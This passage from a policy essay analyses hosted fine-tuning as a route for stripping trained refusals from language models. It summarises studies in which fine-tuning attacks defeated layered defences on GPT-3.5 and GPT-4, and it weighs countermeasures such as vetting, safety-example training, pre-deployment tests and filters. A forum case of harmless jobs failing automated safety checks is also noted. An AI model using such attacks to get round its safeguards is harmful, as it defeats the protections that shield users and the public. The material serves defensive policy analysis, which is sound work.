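One interpretation is that structured access failed, at least for services that include fine-tuning. OpenAI and Amazon kept the weights on their own machines and checked the training files, but still served models that answered most of the requests they had previously refused. The other interpretation is that nobody had properly tried structured access, because companies sold fine-tuning without the controls on modification that structured access requires.

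Henderson and colleagues describe fine-tuning services as fundamentally at odds with the guardrails in the original models, and say that no existing remedy can guarantee protection. The best evidence for this view is an attack on GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, described in the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). The attack defeated a defence with four layers: data screening, added safety examples, a test of the finished model, and classifiers on its outputs. That result is hard to attribute to missing checks. In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute put defences against attacks such as fine-tuning at a "much earlier stage" than defences against jailbreaks, and thought the problem might be a lot harder.

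The early services, however, fell well short of what Shevlane described. In 2021, outside developers needed OpenAI's approval to build an application on GPT-3. Two years later, Qi and colleagues could retrain GPT-3.5 Turbo as ordinary customers, and their files went through only automated checks. Google did not screen training data when Murphy and colleagues tested its service. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, lists four kinds of harm that the company checks for: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The list does not include cyberattacks or biological weapons, which dominate the policy debate.

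Much of the disagreement comes down to whether a host's defences fail independently. Suppose each of four layers misses 40% of attacks. If the failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all four is

0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026

or under 3%. If whatever fools one layer also fools the rest, the share stays at 40%, and adding a fifth layer of the same kind achieves little. The GPT-4 experiment suggests that automated layers can share a weakness. But none of those four layers looked at who the customer was or what else the account had been doing, and checks of that sort would probably fail for different reasons.

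None of the attack studies ran a fair test, in which a host would use every control it could reasonably afford, including identity checks and reviews of accounts over time, while skilled testers tried to misuse the service for several weeks. If the testers usually kept a working model long enough to finish a serious project, that would be strong evidence against including fine-tuning in structured access. If the host usually caught them early without turning away many honest customers, the earlier failures would look like the result of missing controls.

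Until somebody does, the missing controls seem the better explanation for the attacks of 2023 and those on Google's service. The GPT-4 experiment is more damaging, since it counts against any service that sells fine-tuning to strangers with only automated checks, which is how most companies have sold it.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and weights

Structured access can allow some uses of a model and restrict others. *Policy Approaches*, part of NTIA's 2024 report, describes a regime that would determine who may run a model, who may fine-tune it, and who may use it in other applications. For example, a host could let anyone prompt a model but let only approved organisations fine-tune it. NTIA presented such a regime as one of several options for restriction, alongside export controls and licences, and did not recommend adopting it at the time.

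Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more control over a model than prompting does, but less than holding the weights. How close it is to either depends on the risk being considered. If a fine-tuning API is poorly screened, customers can remove trained refusals almost as easily as if they had downloaded the model. The host still has nearly as much ability to prevent copying, monitor use and withdraw access as it has with prompting. Stricter controls by the host make fine-tuning more like prompting.

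Researchers have proposed arrangements that fall between a fine-tuning API and a full release. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers letting users download and train most of a model while the provider protects a small safety-critical part by freezing it, encrypting it, or combining it with the rest only when the model runs. The paper excludes attackers who bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. This is a large exclusion because a well-funded attacker would have obvious reasons to try these methods.

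Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model between the user's device and the provider's server. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and it is unclear how much harder this becomes with larger models. A provider could also release an encrypted model that works only on inputs the provider has encrypted, but current systems of this kind can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than any recent language model has. Hosted fine-tuning is therefore currently the only practical option in this part of the scale.

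### Fine-tuning as a step towards open weights

In a staged release, a developer starts with limited access and widens it as evidence about the risks comes in. One commenter, Anthony Barrett, told the NTIA that developers should withhold weights until a period of structured access had passed without substantial harm.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues for something similar from the perspective of an open-weight developer. The company publishes the weights of its Inkling models and sells hosted fine-tuning through Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in both. It accepts that releasing weights is irreversible and that indiscriminate release would be unsafe. It mainly argues that safety depends on the world a model enters as well as on the model. Defenders need to work with capable models before they can prepare for them, but every expansion of access also gives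 more people the chance to misuse those models.

The company's answer is to give different groups different kinds of access:

- Defenders get early use of the model to find and patch weaknesses, as a small group of organisations did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.
- Vetted defenders can fine-tune it. The winners of a US government contest in automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
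- Vetted safety researchers can examine its internals.
- The public gets monitored access before any release of the weights.

Thinking Machines says that fine-tuning makes more misuse possible than prompting does, but is less risky than releasing the weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. The company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each point, so the process would not automatically end in a release. It admits that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify the next step or what should stop it.

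Taking the risks in this order is sensible, but without stopping rules it is hard to tell how much it would restrain a company that wanted to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues also note that a developer using a fine-tuning API to prepare for an open release will usually not want to restrict the training data, since the aim is to see what people would do with the weights. The host learns less about misuse if it screens strictly, but without screening it gives up part of the protection that made this stage safer than a release.

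Even an unrestricted trial would understate the risk of releasing the weights, because people planning serious misuse have a good reason to avoid a monitored service if they expect to get the weights a few months later. Finding little misuse during a trial is therefore weak evidence that a release would be safe. Paid testers would be more informative because they have no reason to wait.

Few developers of open models have reported doing any of this. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release as a safety measure in the documentation of the ten most downloaded model families released in 2025, though some developers may have staged their releases without saying so. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access may undermine safety, still supports staged release, but only as an initial filter against the most foreseeable harms.

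### Designs open to a host

A company that wants to keep selling fine-tuning has several ways to make it safer, all of which cost something.

A provider could vet its customers. Shevlane suggested tiers of access for different kinds of user, and Microsoft already requires approval for training GPT-5. Vetting doesn't depend on what a training file looks like, but it is expensive relative to the price of fine-tuning. If a reviewer on $40 an hour spent half an hour on each job, the review would cost $20, about eight times the price of OpenAI's $2.40 example. Approving each customer once would spread that cost over many jobs. Vetting also wouldn't stop honest customers from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards, and a criminal may be able to use a respectable company's account.

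Vetting also gives the host a lot of power over who may build what. Shevlane anticipated this objection and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. A shared platform could also host many developers' models and employ experts to decide on access, which would help universities and small companies that can't afford a vetting department.

Restricting the data or the training settings takes less work than vetting customers because software can enforce it. The benefit varies a lot from model to model, as the Gemini comparison showed, and tight limits make the service worse for everyone. A security company may need training data that any sensible filter would reject. It would need an exemption, and the provider would again have to vet customers to decide who gets one.

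A host could test every tuned model before serving it. Microsoft's system runs simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers exceeds a preset limit, which customers can't change. To protect privacy, the evaluation records only whether the model passed, so an investigator would later have little evidence of why it passed or failed.

Tests like this can also reject harmless work. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it, and the tuned model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then repeated an old job that had passed, with the same data and settings, and it failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this and advised waiting a day or two before trying again. A business that depends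 on retraining its model every week would find such failures hard to plan around. A model can also pass the tests and still be unsafe. Qi and colleagues built one that looked nearly safe on a standard test but failed badly outside it.

#### Safety training during the customer's job

A host can also change the training objective, which otherwise includes only the customer's examples. In a simple version, it adds a collection of harmful requests hⱼ paired with refusals rⱼ and looks for the change in weights Δθ that minimises

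Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ) + λ Σⱼ −log p(rⱼ | hⱼ; θ + Δθ)

The first sum covers the customer's messages uᵢ and target responses aᵢ, and the second rewards the model for continuing to refuse. The number λ sets the balance between them. If it is too small, fine-tuning weakens the refusals, and if it is too large, the model learns the customer's task badly or starts refusing reasonable requests. *Antibody* (2026) similarly describes the host's problem as limiting the damage from harmful examples without degrading performance on the legitimate task.

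The accuracy lost by adding safety defences to fine-tuning can be modest. *RefusalGuard* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.5% on mathematics problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but 70.0% and 68.0% with two existing defences. Some customers would accept such a loss, but not those paying for a gain of similar size. *RefusalGuard*'s own method, which tries to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, kept the models much safer during harmless training while remaining competitive on mathematics.

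This looks like the most useful of these designs against accidental damage, because it works even when the host has no reason to suspect anything. It is less convincing against a determined attacker, because added safety examples were among the four defences that failed on GPT-4.

#### Filters and capability limits

Filters outside the model still work after fine-tuning, but they add delay and sometimes block legitimate answers. Microsoft lets customers configure their own content filters, which is useful for a hospital or a crime novelist. But if customers can loosen a filter, the host needs a minimum level of filtering that nobody can switch off, at least for the most serious kinds of misuse.

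The last option is to refuse to fine-tune any model above a set level of capability. The host would not have to tell good modifications of those models from bad ones, but customers with the most demanding work could only prompt the best models, not train them. Setting the level is also difficult. A host could use the best open-weight model as its limit, on the reasoning that attackers would gain little from tuning a weaker one. However, that limit would rise each time a better open-weight model was released, and if an open-weight model became dangerous, the rule would permit fine-tuning that made a closed model equally dangerous.

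These designs work better in combination. A host could let anyone fine-tune small models, with automated checks and safety training, reserve stronger models for vetted customers, and not allow fine-tuning of the strongest. This is close to the tiers Shevlane had in mind. Parts of it already exist, though companies seem to have adopted them mostly for commercial reasons.

### How outsiders judge the hosts

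Customers and regulators can see little of what a host does with a training file, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to compare companies. One of its 37 indicators, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", covers whether a company keeps customers from removing a model's safety measures through fine-tuning. The index distinguishes hosted fine-tuning, where it says core safety filters remain active, from a release of weights, where users can disable all safety measures unless the model resists tampering.

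Over three editions, the institute recorded the following about companies' leading models and the closed models that customers could tune:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights private; Claude 3 Haiku tunable | Same | Same |
| OpenAI | Weights private; GPT-4o and o4-mini tunable | Weights private; GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini tunable | Same models, existing customers only |
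| Google | Weights private; Gemini 2.0 Flash tunable | Weights private; five Gemini models tunable | Weights private; four Gemini models tunable |
| Meta | Weights public | Weights public | Weights private |
| xAI | Weights private | Weights private | Weights private |
| DeepSeek | Weights public | Weights public | Weights public |
| Z.ai | Weights public | Weights public | Weights public |
| Alibaba | No entry | Weights private | Weights private |
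| Mistral | No entry | No entry | Weights public |

The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the leading public models. According to all three editions, Anthropic's and Google's hosted services have safety mitigations.

That phrase is less informative than it sounds. For Google, the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition links to documentation on the Gemini API's safety settings, which suggests that the Institute was crediting filters on the model's use, not data screening. The Institute also states in the indicator's rationale that supervised fine-tuning "preserves core safety guardrails". The attack studies tested this assumption and found evidence against it. It is defensible if "guardrails" means only external filters, but not if the term includes trained refusals.

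The index cannot settle the matter because it relies on public documents and companies' survey answers, and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning, the institute treats the service as unavailable to the public, so companies are not penalized for failing to disclose it. Expert reviewers also don't grade this indicator separately. They give one grade for Current Harms, a group of nine indicators that also covers privacy, watermarks and military use, and they decide how much each indicator counts. In the 2026 edition, Z.ai got a C− for the group despite publishing its leading model's weights, while xAI kept its weights private and got an F.

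The indicator is a useful record of which models customers can change. To judge how well hosts protect those models, the institute would need results from independent attacks, including how long the testers kept their access.

### What closing fine-tuning costs

Stopping customer fine-tuning altogether would end the risk, but it would also take something away from people who mean no harm.

Without hosted fine-tuning of closed models, small firms lose a cheap way to adapt a model. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says that training a model without a hosted service involved hiring an infrastructure team, finding graphics processors, setting up software and dealing with failed runs. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this account, but the work is real, and a large company can take it on far more easily than a small one. The loss is smaller than it was in 2023, because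 customers can now use prompting for much of what once required fine-tuning, and several hosts will tune an open-weight model instead.

Many safety researchers can also switch to open-weight models. In *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, Redwood Research, which had received early access to Tinker, expected it to make reinforcement-learning experiments on large models substantially easier and to increase the number of safety papers that use them. Redwood also saw a security benefit in such services, since an AI company could let its own staff run experiments without giving them access to weights that somebody might steal. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests another use, testing whether filtering a model's original training data reduces what it can later learn to do.

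Auditors of closed models have no such substitute. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous GPT-6 would be without its refusals learns little from tuning a different company's model. Outsiders discovered the weaknesses of hosted fine-tuning by using it, so a host that closes the service to new customers also shuts out people who might find further problems. The company can still run such tests itself, but then the public has to trust the results it reports.

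A host can avoid this without keeping a public service open. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 under an arrangement with OpenAI before ordinary customers could, and published their findings. Shevlane went further and suggested that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. A host could afford to vet and closely supervise a few dozen known auditors, which would be uneconomic with thousands of customers paying a few dollars a job.
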